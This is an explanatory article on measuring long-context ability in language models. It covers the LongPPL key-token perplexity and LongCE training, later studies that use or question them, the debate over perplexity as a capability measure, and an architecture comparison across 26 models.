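Fang and colleagues find the equivalent of answer tokens in a document using the long-short difference, which is how much a token's log probability rises when the model has the full context rather than a short one. On LongEval, where the answers are known, most number tokens gained more than 2 nats and most other tokens gained less than 0.5. Classifying tokens by this difference alone identified the number tokens with 85.6% accuracy.

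Some of the errors were tokens that the full context made easier to predict but that were still hard to predict. The researchers therefore added a second quantity, the long-context likelihood, which is ln P(token | full context). Using both quantities raised accuracy to 98.2%.

The resulting rule uses a reference model, which is usually different from the model under evaluation. A token is a key token if, according to the reference model,

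ln P(token | full context) − ln P(token | last 4,096 tokens) > 2

and

ln P(token | full context) > −2

The first condition means that the full context makes the token at least 7.4 times as likely. The second means that the token's probability with the full context is above 13.5%. Here is how the rule would treat three tokens from the invented novel:

| Token | Probability with full context | With last 4,096 tokens | Long-short difference | Long-context likelihood | Key token? |
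|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsden | 0.60 | 0.02 | 3.40 | −0.51 | Yes |
| from | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 | −0.69 | No |
| Trieste | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.91 | −3.00 | No |

The evaluator then gives the full context to the model under evaluation and averages its loss over the key tokens:

LongPPL = exp( (sum of the model's losses on key tokens) / (number of key tokens) )

If "Marsden" were the only key token, a model that gave it a probability of 0.4 would have a LongPPL of 2.5. A model that could no longer use the first chapter and gave "Marsden" a probability of 0.004 would have a LongPPL of 250, although the two models' ordinary perplexities over a long passage would be almost the same.

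LongPPL does not measure how much distant text improves the evaluated model's predictions. A model that predicts text better in general will usually also have a lower LongPPL.

In practice, the short context varies between 4,096 and 5,119 tokens, because the researchers move the window in steps of 1,024 to save time. If the evaluated model and the reference model have different tokenizers, the researchers match the key tokens by the stretches of text they cover. Scoring a document with a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.8 seconds for ordinary perplexity, 11.3 seconds for LongPPL with an 8-billion-parameter reference model and 56.4 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter one. But the reference model needs to process each document only once, however many models an evaluator compares.

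### Nine models and 50 government reports

Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL on 50 documents from GovReport, a collection of US government reports, at lengths of up to 32K tokens. The main reference model was Qwen2-72B-Instruct. They compared the results for nine models with scores on LongBench, LongEval and RULER, using prompts of up to about 32K tokens. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1:

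| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | +0.31 | +0.33 |
| Perplexity with all tokens weighted by their gain | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL, reference model Qwen2-72B | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, reference model Llama-3.1-8B | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |

The weighted version keeps every token and multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a maximum. It probably does worse because there are so many tokens that don't need long context. If 1.4% of tokens had a weight of 5 and the rest had a weight of 1, the 1.4% would contribute only about 7% of the total weight.

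The nine models show a correlation between LongPPL and these scores, but they are too few to estimate its strength precisely. The 95% confidence interval for LongPPL's correlation of −0.84 runs from about −0.97 to −0.40. For ordinary perplexity's correlation of +0.33, the interval runs from about −0.43 to +0.82.

The figures for the individual models show that the comparison is also somewhat unfair to ordinary perplexity. In this table, YaRN is an extended version of Mistral, not Llama 2, and the last column gives LongPPL with each model as its own reference.

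| Model | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL, Qwen2-72B | LongPPL, Mistral Large 2 | LongPPL, Llama-3.1-8B | LongPPL, itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 3.67 | 2.08 | 2.50 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| FILM | 4.47 | 2.49 | 3.17 | 2.03 | 1.64 |
| Mistral | 4.25 | 2.68 | 3.49 | 2.19 | 1.68 |
| Qwen1.5 | 5.23 | 2.97 | 2.93 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Phi-3 | 5.42 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 2.41 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2 | 4.97 | 2.99 | 2.73 | 2.29 | 1.65 |
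| Yi | 5.11 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 2.86 | 1.75 |
| YaRN | 4.17 | 3.67 | 4.88 | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| CLEX | 4.13 | 3.70 | 4.60 | 2.92 | 1.68 |

The five models with the lowest ordinary perplexity are the five whose tokenizers have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Yi, Phi-3 and the two Qwen models have vocabularies at least twice as large, which tends to raise the loss per token. Perplexity per word might have correlated better with the benchmarks.

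Tokenizers can't explain everything, though, because among the five models with small vocabularies, YaRN and CLEX have lower ordinary perplexity than Mistral and FILM but much higher LongPPL. Another possible reason is that Mistral and FILM were trained to follow instructions, which can raise a model's perplexity on ordinary documents while improving its benchmark scores.

### How much depends on the reference model

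With all three reference models, Mixtral ranks first and Yi, YaRN and CLEX take the last three places, but the order of the five models in between varies. When the reference changes from Qwen2-72B to Mistral Large 2, FILM falls from second to fifth and Qwen2 rises from sixth to second, which reverses their order. LongPPL thus seems better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking models of similar ability, much like ordinary perplexity in the controlled study of extension methods.

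The table shows no simple pattern of reference models favoring related models, even though each reference model selects tokens that it predicts well itself. Qwen2-72B ranks the smaller Qwen2 lower than the other two reference models do, and Mistral Large 2 ranks Mistral and FILM, which is based on Mistral, behind both Qwen models.

When each model selects its own key tokens, LongPPL no longer distinguishes most of them. Seven of the nine models score between 1.64 and 1.68, and CLEX ties with Mistral. This happens because the rule's second condition keeps only tokens that the selecting model already predicts with a probability above 13.5%, so a model that selects its own tokens can't have a LongPPL above 7.4. Even if it misses most of the connections to distant text, the tokens it misses are left out of its score.

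Without that second condition, however, LongPPL barely correlated with the benchmarks, even with a separate reference model. The exact thresholds matter less. Raising the second threshold from −2 to −1 strengthened the correlation with RULER from −0.84 to −0.92, while lowering the first from 2 to 1 weakened it to −0.69. Fang and colleagues took their default thresholds from the LongEval experiment and did not tune them to improve these correlations.

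### Training that gives key tokens more weight

Correlations across nine existing models leave open whether better prediction of such tokens leads to better task performance. Fang and colleagues tested this by changing how models train. Ordinary training gives the loss on every token the same weight. Their alternative, LongCE, multiplies each token's loss by

min( P(token | full context) / P(token | short context), 5 )

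Both probabilities come from the model being trained. If distant text does not help predict a token, that token's weight is about 1. If the token "Marsden" has a probability of 0.4 with the full context and 0.004 without it, the ratio is 100 and the token's weight is 5.

They extended three models to 32K tokens with each kind of training. EABF, the extension method in four of the five settings, changes RoPE's rotation speeds and rescales attention. The table shows scores after 200 training steps, with ordinary training first and LongCE second:

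| Model, extension method and training text | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, EABF, books | 26.9 / 28.2 | 24 / 46 | 42.7 / 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, position interpolation, books | 25.4 / 25.8 | 26 / 42 | 35.7 / 36.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, EABF, research papers | 23.8 / 25.0 | 14 / 16 | 51.9 / 58.6 |
| Mistral 7B, EABF, research papers | 28.4 / 31.1 | 12 / 26 | 42.9 / 43.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, EABF, research papers | 28.2 / 28.9 | 14 / 18 | 52.3 / 62.5 |

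LongCE did better in all 15 comparisons, but the gains varied widely. The LongEval scores are all multiples of 2, which suggests the test had 50 questions. If so, the largest gain was 11 more correct answers and the smallest was one. RULER scores rose by less than a point in two settings.

LongCE also takes longer, because the model computes each token's probability twice. In the first setting, 200 steps took 12.5 hours instead of 7. But after only 100 steps, or roughly 6 hours, LongCE scored 46% on LongEval and 48.3 on RULER, compared with 24% and 42.7 for 200 steps of ordinary training. A faster variant that took 9.5 hours did even better on both tests but scored 25.8 on LongBench, below ordinary training's 26.9. On six tests with short inputs, LongCE and ordinary training both averaged 36.9.

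These results are stronger evidence than the correlations are that such tokens matter for long-context tasks, because only the token weights in the training loss changed. They are weaker evidence for LongPPL's selection rule, because LongCE has no likelihood condition and uses the model's own scores to weight tokens, and LongPPL fails with either of those choices.

In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) independently tested a similar idea and found smaller gains. They extended Llama-3 8B from 8K to 32K tokens and weighted each token by the absolute difference between its losses with short and long context. Their best variant for long inputs, which ignored tokens with small differences, raised the LongBench score from 44.4 to 46.5 and the average RULER score from 89.9 to 90.4. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with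 short questions, from 63.4 to 60.2. Another variant, which took the short-context losses from a frozen copy of the original model, avoided that drop but reached only 45.1 on LongBench.

LongPPL's strict rule can leave out tokens that distant text helps predict, as an example from Helm and colleagues shows. In *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the character Melquíades returns after 10,000 tokens without a mention. The model's loss on "Mel", the first token of his name, was 4.84 with 8K tokens of context and 3.76 with 32K, so the distant text nearly tripled the probability, from 0.8% to 2.3%. With this model as the reference, "Mel" would still fail both conditions, because the gain is only 1.08 nats and the final probability is far below 13.5%. With a stronger reference model, it might pass. But often several characters could plausibly appear next, and then even a perfect reader could not predict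 the name with much confidence.

### LongPPL as the main measure in two studies of small models

Liu and colleagues also cite LongPPL as a reason to trust perplexity on long texts again. By 2026, researchers were using it to compare models too small to do well on most long-context benchmarks. Benchmark scores for such models tend to stay near zero or fluctuate during training, whereas LongPPL changes smoothly. *Cracks in the Foundation* also uses LongPPL, alongside HELMET and RULER.

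In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models in which half the layers use full attention and the other half use a substitute that needs less computation, either a sliding window or recurrence, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. They trained six such designs and an ordinary full-attention model on 16K-token inputs. Loss on short web documents was almost identical for all seven. LongPPL on government reports differed widely early in training and was worst for the design with the largest sliding window, 2,048 tokens. These differences mostly disappeared with more training.

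Qiao and colleagues suggest that a large window slows learning because it contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token. The full-attention layers then get little training signal for retrieving anything from further back.

They also ran an experiment that directly supports LongPPL. Limiting the full-attention layers of trained models to about the last 2,048 tokens raised LongPPL sharply, while the same limit on the layers that use less compute made little difference. LongPPL therefore responds when a model loses access to distant text, whereas ordinary perplexity often does not.

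However, the researchers had to leave out reports with fewer than ten key tokens, because LongPPL sometimes jumped to extremely large values on them. If a text has five key tokens and a model gives one of them a probability of one in a million, that token alone multiplies LongPPL by 16. This reduced the collection from 10,000 reports to 8,898. The reports averaged only 78 key tokens each, out of about 13,300 tokens.

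In the second study, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, asked how much a model gains from additional training on long texts. They first trained models of five sizes on 4K-token inputs and then on 32K-token inputs, with 109 combinations of model size and training amounts. The results fit the formula

ln(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B/S^β + C/L^γ + D

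where N is the number of parameters, S and L are the amounts of short and long training text, and the researchers estimated the other values from the data. A fit to the 100 runs with the four smaller sizes predicted ln(LongPPL) for the nine runs with the largest to within 2% on average. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because D is negative. With enough parameters and data, it would predict a LongPPL below 1, which would require probabilities above 1.

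The researchers classified the tokens in 10,000 reports of about 32K tokens each, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reference model. Only 1.42% were key tokens, but the model predicted 25.2% fairly well with the full context and slightly or much better with only the last 4,096 tokens. The 25.2% figure leaves out tokens with a loss above 2, so the true share of tokens that distant text made harder to predict must be higher.

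The number of key tokens per report ranged from 6 to 7,127, with a median of 330. The researchers avoided unstable scores by averaging over all key tokens in the collection instead of scoring each report separately. That works well with 10,000 reports, but in a sample of 50, like the one Fang and colleagues used, a single report with 7,000 key tokens could contain almost a quarter of all the key tokens.

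### Better retrieval, but little else

The scaling study also tested whether a falling LongPPL leads to better task scores. The largest model, with 1.22 billion parameters, trained on up to 99 billion tokens of long text. Its average RULER score at 32K rose along the way with no clear sign of leveling off, and most of the improvement came from three of the 13 tasks:

| RULER task | After 4 billion tokens | After 99 billion tokens |
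|---|---|---|
| Find one needle among many similar ones | 51.2 | 71.2 |
| Find all the values given for one label | 10.2 | 28.8 |
| Find the values for several labels | 18.8 | 45.0 |

Scores on the easiest needle tasks were at or near 100% from early on. Scores stayed near the bottom of the scale on the hardest needle task, on variable tracking (following a chain of assignments), and on listing the most common words. Question-answering scores rose and fell without a steady trend.

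After further training on instructions and long-context questions, models that had seen more long text generally had higher average scores across LongBench and three other benchmarks. In one version of this test, the average rose from 26.5 to 30.0. Scores on web search and customer-service tasks also generally rose, with some fluctuation.

This supports LongPPL only up to a point, because almost any measure of prediction would have improved during the same training. Qiao and colleagues checked this with a control called ShortPPL, which is perplexity on the 25.2% of tokens that are better predicted from local text, and it fell too. LongPPL improved 3.4 times as fast as ShortPPL at the start and 2.2 times as fast at the end, so it seems to capture something specific to distant text. But the researchers acknowledge that LongPPL can also fall because a model predicts better in general or becomes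 more familiar with the kind of text in the test.

The study of hybrid designs has a more worrying result. Its researchers removed the position encoding from the full-attention layers of a model with a 128-token sliding window. This lowered LongPPL substantially and left ordinary loss almost unchanged. These are the RULER scores at 16K for models with 0.66 billion parameters:

| Model | Average of eight needle tasks | Average of the other five tasks |
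|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 67.1 | 15.2 |
| Hybrid | 65.9 | 14.5 |
| Hybrid without position encoding in full-attention layers | 82.3 | 5.8 |

The change improved retrieval but lowered scores on the other tasks. The score for finding the most frequent words in a text fell from 35.0 to 0.5. The average LongBench score rose from 17.5 to 19.0, so the benefit wasn't limited to needle retrieval. Models this small do badly at most of the other five tasks anyway, and larger ones might not show the same trade-off. But a developer who relied on LongPPL or the overall RULER average would have missed the declines.

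LongPPL may correlate with task scores because key tokens mostly test copying. A token that is hard to predict from the last 4,096 tokens but easy with the full text will often be a name, number or phrase that appeared earlier. Fang and colleagues tried to rule this out by computing perplexity only on phrases of at least three words that recur in a document. Its correlations with LongBench, LongEval and RULER were −0.41, −0.10 and −0.05, far weaker than LongPPL's. But many recurring phrases in a government report are common expressions, or appeared a few sentences earlier, so a model can predict them without distant text. The test therefore shows that LongPPL measures more than repetition in general, but not that it measures more than copying from far away. To test for that kind of copying, a researcher would have to remove the key tokens that had appeared earlier in the document and check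 whether perplexity on the rest still predicted task scores.

LongPPL's correlation of −0.96 with LongBench is some evidence against the copying explanation, since most LongBench tasks involve answering questions or summarizing. But the nine models also differ in general ability, so those that are good at copying may be good at other tasks too.

All three studies computed LongPPL on GovReport. Government reports are full of agency names, abbreviations and figures that recur many pages apart, so their key tokens could be quite different from those in a novel or a code repository.

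## When the less accurate model has the lower perplexity

LongPPL scores only the tokens that need long context, but it still scores them by the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. That logarithm depends on the model's confidence as well as on whether its first choice was right, so the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity even on well-chosen tokens. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and a nearly opposite one, in which a confident mistake in a long text barely affects perplexity.

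Suppose two models answer the same ten yes-or-no questions:

| Model | Right answers | Probability of the truth when right | Probability of the truth when wrong | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| Y | 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.96 |

Y has the lower perplexity, even though it gets four answers wrong and X gets only one wrong. That one mistake adds 6.9 nats to X's loss, almost 99% of the total. Even a model that gave both answers a probability of 0.5 every time would have a lower perplexity than X, at 2.00.

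The result depends on how extreme the mistake is. If X had given the correct answer a probability of 0.01 on the question it got wrong, its perplexity would be 1.60, well below the other model's. The two models have equal perplexity when that probability is about 0.0013.

### Curves of equal perplexity

To see how common such reversals might be, Veličković and colleagues simplified the problem. In their version, a model answers two-way questions with the same confidence c every time and is right on a share a of them. Its average loss is

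L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

If a second model has a different confidence c′, it has the same perplexity as the first when its accuracy is

a′ = (L + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′)

Plotting a′ against c′ gives a curve of equal perplexity. Models above the curve have lower perplexity than the original model, and models below it have higher perplexity. The table gives points on two such curves, calculated from the formula. Both start from a model with a confidence of 60%:

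| New confidence | Accuracy needed if the original was right 50% of the time | Accuracy needed if the original was right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 77% |
| 80% | 65% | 76% |
| 90% | 72% | 80% |
| 99% | 85% | 88% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 92% |

A model that is 99% confident and right 80% of the time has higher perplexity than one that is 60% confident and no better than a coin toss. The accuracy the more confident model needs to have the lower perplexity approaches 100% as its confidence does, because a model that is certain of a wrong answer has an infinite loss.

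The last column shows a different kind of error. If the original model is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident, a model that is 80% confident can have lower perplexity with an accuracy of 77%. Here perplexity favors the more confident model, although Veličković and colleagues conclude that it tends to favor less confident ones.

For a given accuracy a, the loss in this simplified setting, and therefore the perplexity, is lowest when the model's confidence c equals a. A model that meets this condition is called calibrated. If two calibrated models both do better than chance, the more accurate one has the lower perplexity, so a reversal requires at least one miscalibrated model. In the ten-question example, Y is perfectly calibrated and X is overconfident.

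### Parity on longer strings

Veličković and colleagues then looked for reversals in a trained model. They chose the parity task, in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones and predicts whether the number of ones is odd. The rule is simple, but models like this are known to have trouble applying it to strings longer than those they were trained on.

The researchers trained a small model for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 steps. They tested the copies on new strings of familiar lengths and on strings of 128 bits. They measured log-perplexity (the average loss) and micro-F1, which normally equals accuracy when each question has one answer.

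On familiar lengths, the correlation between log-perplexity and the score was −0.94, so perplexity was a good guide to which copy was best. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

The formula for L helps explain this. At 50% accuracy, raising confidence from 60% to 99% increases the loss from 0.71 to 2.31. At 99% confidence, raising accuracy to 55% lowers the loss only to 2.08. If the copies differ little in accuracy, their perplexity ranking mostly reflects their confidence.

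The experiment is small. All the copies come from one training run, and neighboring copies are likely to behave alike. If accuracy on the 128-bit strings stayed close to 50%, luck could largely determine which copy ranked first. An input of 128 bits is also very short for long-context research. But as in context extension, the model has to work at lengths it did not see in training, where its confidence may no longer match its accuracy.

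### A confident mistake in a long string

In a long text, a confident mistake can cost too little instead of too much. Veličković and colleagues prove this for a copying task, in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to repeat the string. Their proof makes four assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. Its position encoding meets a technical condition called compactness, which most common encodings, including RoPE, satisfy.
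- The model always outputs the symbol it considers most likely.
- It never gives any symbol a probability below some fixed minimum above zero.
- There is an endless string whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly, with the probability of each bit above one half by a fixed margin.

The theorem then implies that, at every sufficiently large length, the model copies some other string wrongly, even though that string's log-perplexity is arbitrarily close to that of the correctly copied one. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied string approaches zero, a perfect score, as the strings get longer.

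The argument is easiest to follow with an invented model that copies 1,000 zeros correctly, giving each one a probability of 0.999:

1. Change the last of the 1,000 zeros in the input to a one. The correct output is now 999 zeros and a one.
2. An earlier theorem, by Pasten and colleagues (2025), shows that such a model reacts very little to a small enough change. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a tiny share of their positions, the model's probabilities are nearly the same for both. Changing one bit affects a smaller share of the input the longer the string is.
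3. If the string is long enough, the model therefore still considers zero the most likely symbol at every position. It outputs 1,000 zeros, and the last is wrong.
4. If the probability of the final one is about 0.001, the mistake costs 6.9 nats. Averaged over 1,000 bits, that is 0.007 nats, and perplexity rises from 1.001 to 1.008. Over 100,000 bits, the mistake would add only 0.00007 nats to the average.

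The theorem does not establish whether 1,000 bits would be enough for any real model. The paper's formula for the required length contains a sign error, but correcting it does not change the conclusion. The theorem also assumes that a model can copy at least one string of every length, which is a strong assumption because real models make mistakes on long strings.

The researchers also considered models that pick each symbol at random according to its probability, as most chatbots do. To produce a long output without errors, such a model must assign a very high probability to each correct symbol. At 99% per bit, it would copy 100 bits perfectly only 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it would succeed 99% of the time. But if it assigns such high probabilities to a string that is long enough, it will probably output the same string when a single bit of the input changes.

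They tested the prediction on a small model trained to copy up to 16 bits and on Gemma 3 4B, Google's 4-billion-parameter general language model. One string was all zeros, and the other ended in a one. As the strings grew longer, both models' predictions for the two strings became more alike. The probability of copying the final one correctly fell sharply, while the two log-perplexities moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

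A mistake like this may also be hard to remove by further training. Training adjusts a model in proportion to the gradient of its average loss, and Veličković and colleagues show that this gradient shrinks toward zero on the wrongly copied string as the string gets longer.

The theorem compares one model's results on two inputs, so it does not show that an evaluator using perplexity would choose the wrong model from a pair. But an evaluator who sees a nearly perfect perplexity on a long input may wrongly conclude that the model has used all of it.

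### Would selecting tokens help?

Fang and colleagues argue that perplexity fails only because it averages over the wrong tokens. If so, perplexity on the right tokens should rank models by accuracy. Veličković and colleagues argue that the logarithmic score is also at fault, in which case some models should still be ranked in the wrong order even on those tokens, especially when their confidence does not match their accuracy.

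The copying theorem fits Fang and colleagues' view. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem depends almost entirely on averaging, and that LongPPL might avoid the problem because it scores far fewer tokens. In the example, scoring only the final token would give a perplexity of 1,000 instead of 1.008.

However, LongPPL would first have to identify that token. Its reference model is usually also a Transformer, so the theorem can apply to it too. If the reference model confidently copies long strings of zeros, at some length it will also give the final 1 a very low probability, and LongPPL's rule will exclude the token. In a random string of bits, no token would qualify. Guessing blindly already gives each bit a probability of 0.5, so even perfect knowledge gains only 0.69 nats, less than the 2 nats the rule requires.

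Selecting key tokens doesn't change the result for the ten yes-or-no questions. All ten tokens are answers, so there is no filler to remove, and Y still has the lower perplexity. Selection can even make the problem worse. X's mistake would add 0.007 nats to the average loss over a document of 1,000 tokens, but 0.69 nats if the ten answers were the only key tokens.

Fang and colleagues' retrieval results may include such a case. On the 2K prompts, Yi was more accurate, but CLEX had the lower perplexity on the numbers. These perplexities mean CLEX typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.76, and Yi about 0.67. Yi may have been underconfident, like the 90%-accurate model in the table, although the two models' tokenizers could also have affected the comparison.

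An evaluator could instead correct the models' confidence before comparing them. For example, dividing the log odds of all X's probabilities by 2.75 moves them closer to 0.5. The probability X assigns to the truth becomes 0.84 on the nine right answers and 0.075 on the wrong one. X still gives the same answers, but its average loss falls to 0.41, below Y's 0.67. However, choosing the divisor requires questions with known answers, which the evaluator could also use to measure accuracy directly.

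### When confident errors should cost more

Perplexity's heavy penalty for confident mistakes is useful when people act on a model's probabilities. A gambler could bet at even odds on each of the ten questions, dividing all their money between "yes" and "no" according to a model's probabilities. After each question, the gambler would have twice the amount placed on the right answer. The model with the lower average loss always leaves the gambler with more money. With model X, $100 would become about $94, because the one mistake more than cancels the gains from the other nine questions. With model Y, it would become about $122.

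The logarithmic score also encourages calibrated probabilities. If an answer is right 70% of the time, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving it a probability of 0.7. Accuracy counts an answer the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.999, so it can't show whether a user should double-check that answer.

But most long-context tests, including retrieval and question answering, grade only the model's answer. X is clearly better on these tests, and a user looking for a fact in a long document would usually prefer it too. How often the two goals conflict depends on how well calibrated models are. Veličković and colleagues cite research that found language models mostly calibrated, and other studies that found modern neural networks overconfident. In Lufkin and colleagues' tests on books and scientific documents, confidence stayed close to accuracy, but the parity experiment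 suggests that confidence and accuracy may diverge more on inputs unlike the training data.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

Whether perplexity tracks ability became a policy question on November 30, 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. They proposed perplexity as the shared measure and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

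Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other techniques only make use of it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He also notes that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, although it can greatly improve the model's answers.

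Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. According to Cotra and Denain, log-perplexity has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

In his reply of December 4, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training on text. But loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower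 loss, about 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan concludes that a model's loss can indicate a likely lower limit on its capability, but not an upper limit. Selecting tokens or correcting the models' confidence would not close this gap, because the loss describes the model before reinforcement learning and the index describes it afterwards. Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but wants developers to track capability scores measured after all training.

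## Twenty-six similar models that loss could not tell apart

Developers usually extend a model's context near the end of training, long after they have chosen its architecture. If they could use loss to predict early on which architectures would extend well, they could avoid spending most of a training run on one that doesn't. *Cracks in the Foundation* tested this with OlmPool, a set of 26 models that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and two universities trained for the purpose. The models had similar losses before extension. After extension, the best scored almost twice as high as the worst on long-context tasks, and loss was a poor predictor of which would do well.

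### Four choices, one training recipe

The models have 7.0 to 8.1 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained each one (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) on 140 billion tokens, with the same data, tokenizer and learning rate. They then adjusted RoPE for longer inputs and continued training for 10 billion tokens on 64K-token sequences. The models differ mainly in four choices that affect attention:

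- Normalization of queries and keys, or QK norm. Before the model compares the current token's vector, the query, with the keys in its cache, QK norm rescales both to a standard size, which makes training more stable. The researchers also varied whether each layer's general normalization step comes before or after its main computation. Models with the later step broke down during training unless they also had QK norm.
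- Shared key-value heads. Most of these models have 32 attention heads per layer, each with its own queries. If groups of four heads share one set of keys and values, the cache shrinks to a quarter of its size.
- Sliding-window layers. In some models, three of every four layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens.
- Pretraining length. Some models learned from sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192, which speeds up training.

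According to Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026), Llama 3 uses shared heads, Qwen 3 adds QK norm, Olmo 3 combines QK norm with sliding windows, and Gemma 3 uses all three.

HELMET scores at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. RULER scores ranged from 44.7 to 67.7, although the paper's detailed results put the minimum at 44.4. The table shows six of the models, all pretrained on 8K sequences. Those named after Llama, Qwen and Olmo share only the architecture of the originals:

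| Design | QK norm | Sets of keys and values | Sliding windows | HELMET | RULER | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the pool | No | 16 | No | 56.4 | 67.7 | 3.50 |
| Olmo 3 without QK norm | No | 32 | Yes | 53.7 | 64.2 | 4.28 |
| Llama 3 | No | 8 | No | 52.4 | 64.6 | 3.57 |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | 32 | Yes | 47.5 | 54.1 | 4.38 |
| Qwen 3 | Yes | 8 | No | 46.9 | 62.9 | 3.47 |
| Worst in the pool | Yes | 8 | Yes | 29.9 | 45.7 | 4.94 |

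Most of the choices did little harm on their own. Pretraining on shorter sequences lowered HELMET scores by one or two points. Removing QK norm from the Olmo 3 design and moving the general normalization step forward raised the score by 6 points, while the reverse change to the Llama 3 design lowered it by about 4. Sliding windows lowered the score by about one point in a model without shared heads, but by 9 points on average in models with them.

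The smallest of these effects could be due to chance. Four pairs of models differ only in their random initial weights, yet HELMET scores at 32K differ by 1.2 to 4.5 points within each pair.

The researchers' best predictor of a model's HELMET score was simply how many of the four choices it had:

| Number of choices | Models | Average HELMET at 32K | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 54.4 | – |
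| 1 | 5 | 52.1 | 48.7–56.4 |
| 2 | 13 | 46.6 | 42.8–51.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 36.3 | 29.9–42.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 38.4 | 36.9–39.9 |

All seven models with three or four of the choices have both QK norm and sliding windows, so the pool can't show whether other combinations of three would do as much damage.

### What loss could predict

The researchers measured how well various figures predicted HELMET scores at 32K after extension. They used R², the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line fit accounts for. It is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of −0.9 gives an R² of 0.81. The value for LongPPL comes from a calculation with their published results:

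| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of extension | 0.06 |
| Perplexity on WikiText before extension | 0.39 |
| Perplexity on academic text and code before extension | 0.01 to 0.20 |
| Average of 16 short benchmarks before extension | 0.17 |
| HELMET at 8K before extension | 0.32 |
| Number of the four choices | 0.67 |
| LongPPL after extension | 0.65 |

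With 26 models, an R² of about 0.15 is enough to pass the usual 5% significance test, so pretraining loss does carry some information, but it leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained. WikiText gave the best result of 11 text collections, and picking the best of 11 usually overstates the result. WikiText is also not an obvious choice for testing long-range connections. The researchers were surprised that loss during extension predicted scores even less well than pretraining loss, though with so few models this difference may be due to chance.

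Random variation between training runs does not explain why loss did so badly. Changing the starting weights moved training loss and perplexity by, on average, less than 3% of their range across the pool. Loss therefore measured real differences between the models, but differences that had little to do with long context. The short benchmarks and the early HELMET test were much noisier. Different starting weights moved their scores by up to 58% of the range, which probably weakened their correlations.

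LongPPL correlated much more strongly with the task scores, at −0.81 for HELMET and −0.90 for RULER. (The RULER figure leaves out one model whose scores are identical to another's at all five lengths, probably because of a copying error.) But LongPPL seems to penalize sliding windows too heavily. All 15 models with windows have a LongPPL of at least 4.23, and all 11 without them have 3.85 or less. The Olmo 3 design without QK norm has the third-highest HELMET score in the pool, yet its LongPPL is worse than that of every model without windows, including one with a HELMET score of only 42.9. The correlation with HELMET is −0.78 among models with windows and −0.62 among those without. LongPPL is thus informative within each group but can mislead a developer deciding whether to use windows at all.

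### Why the average barely moves

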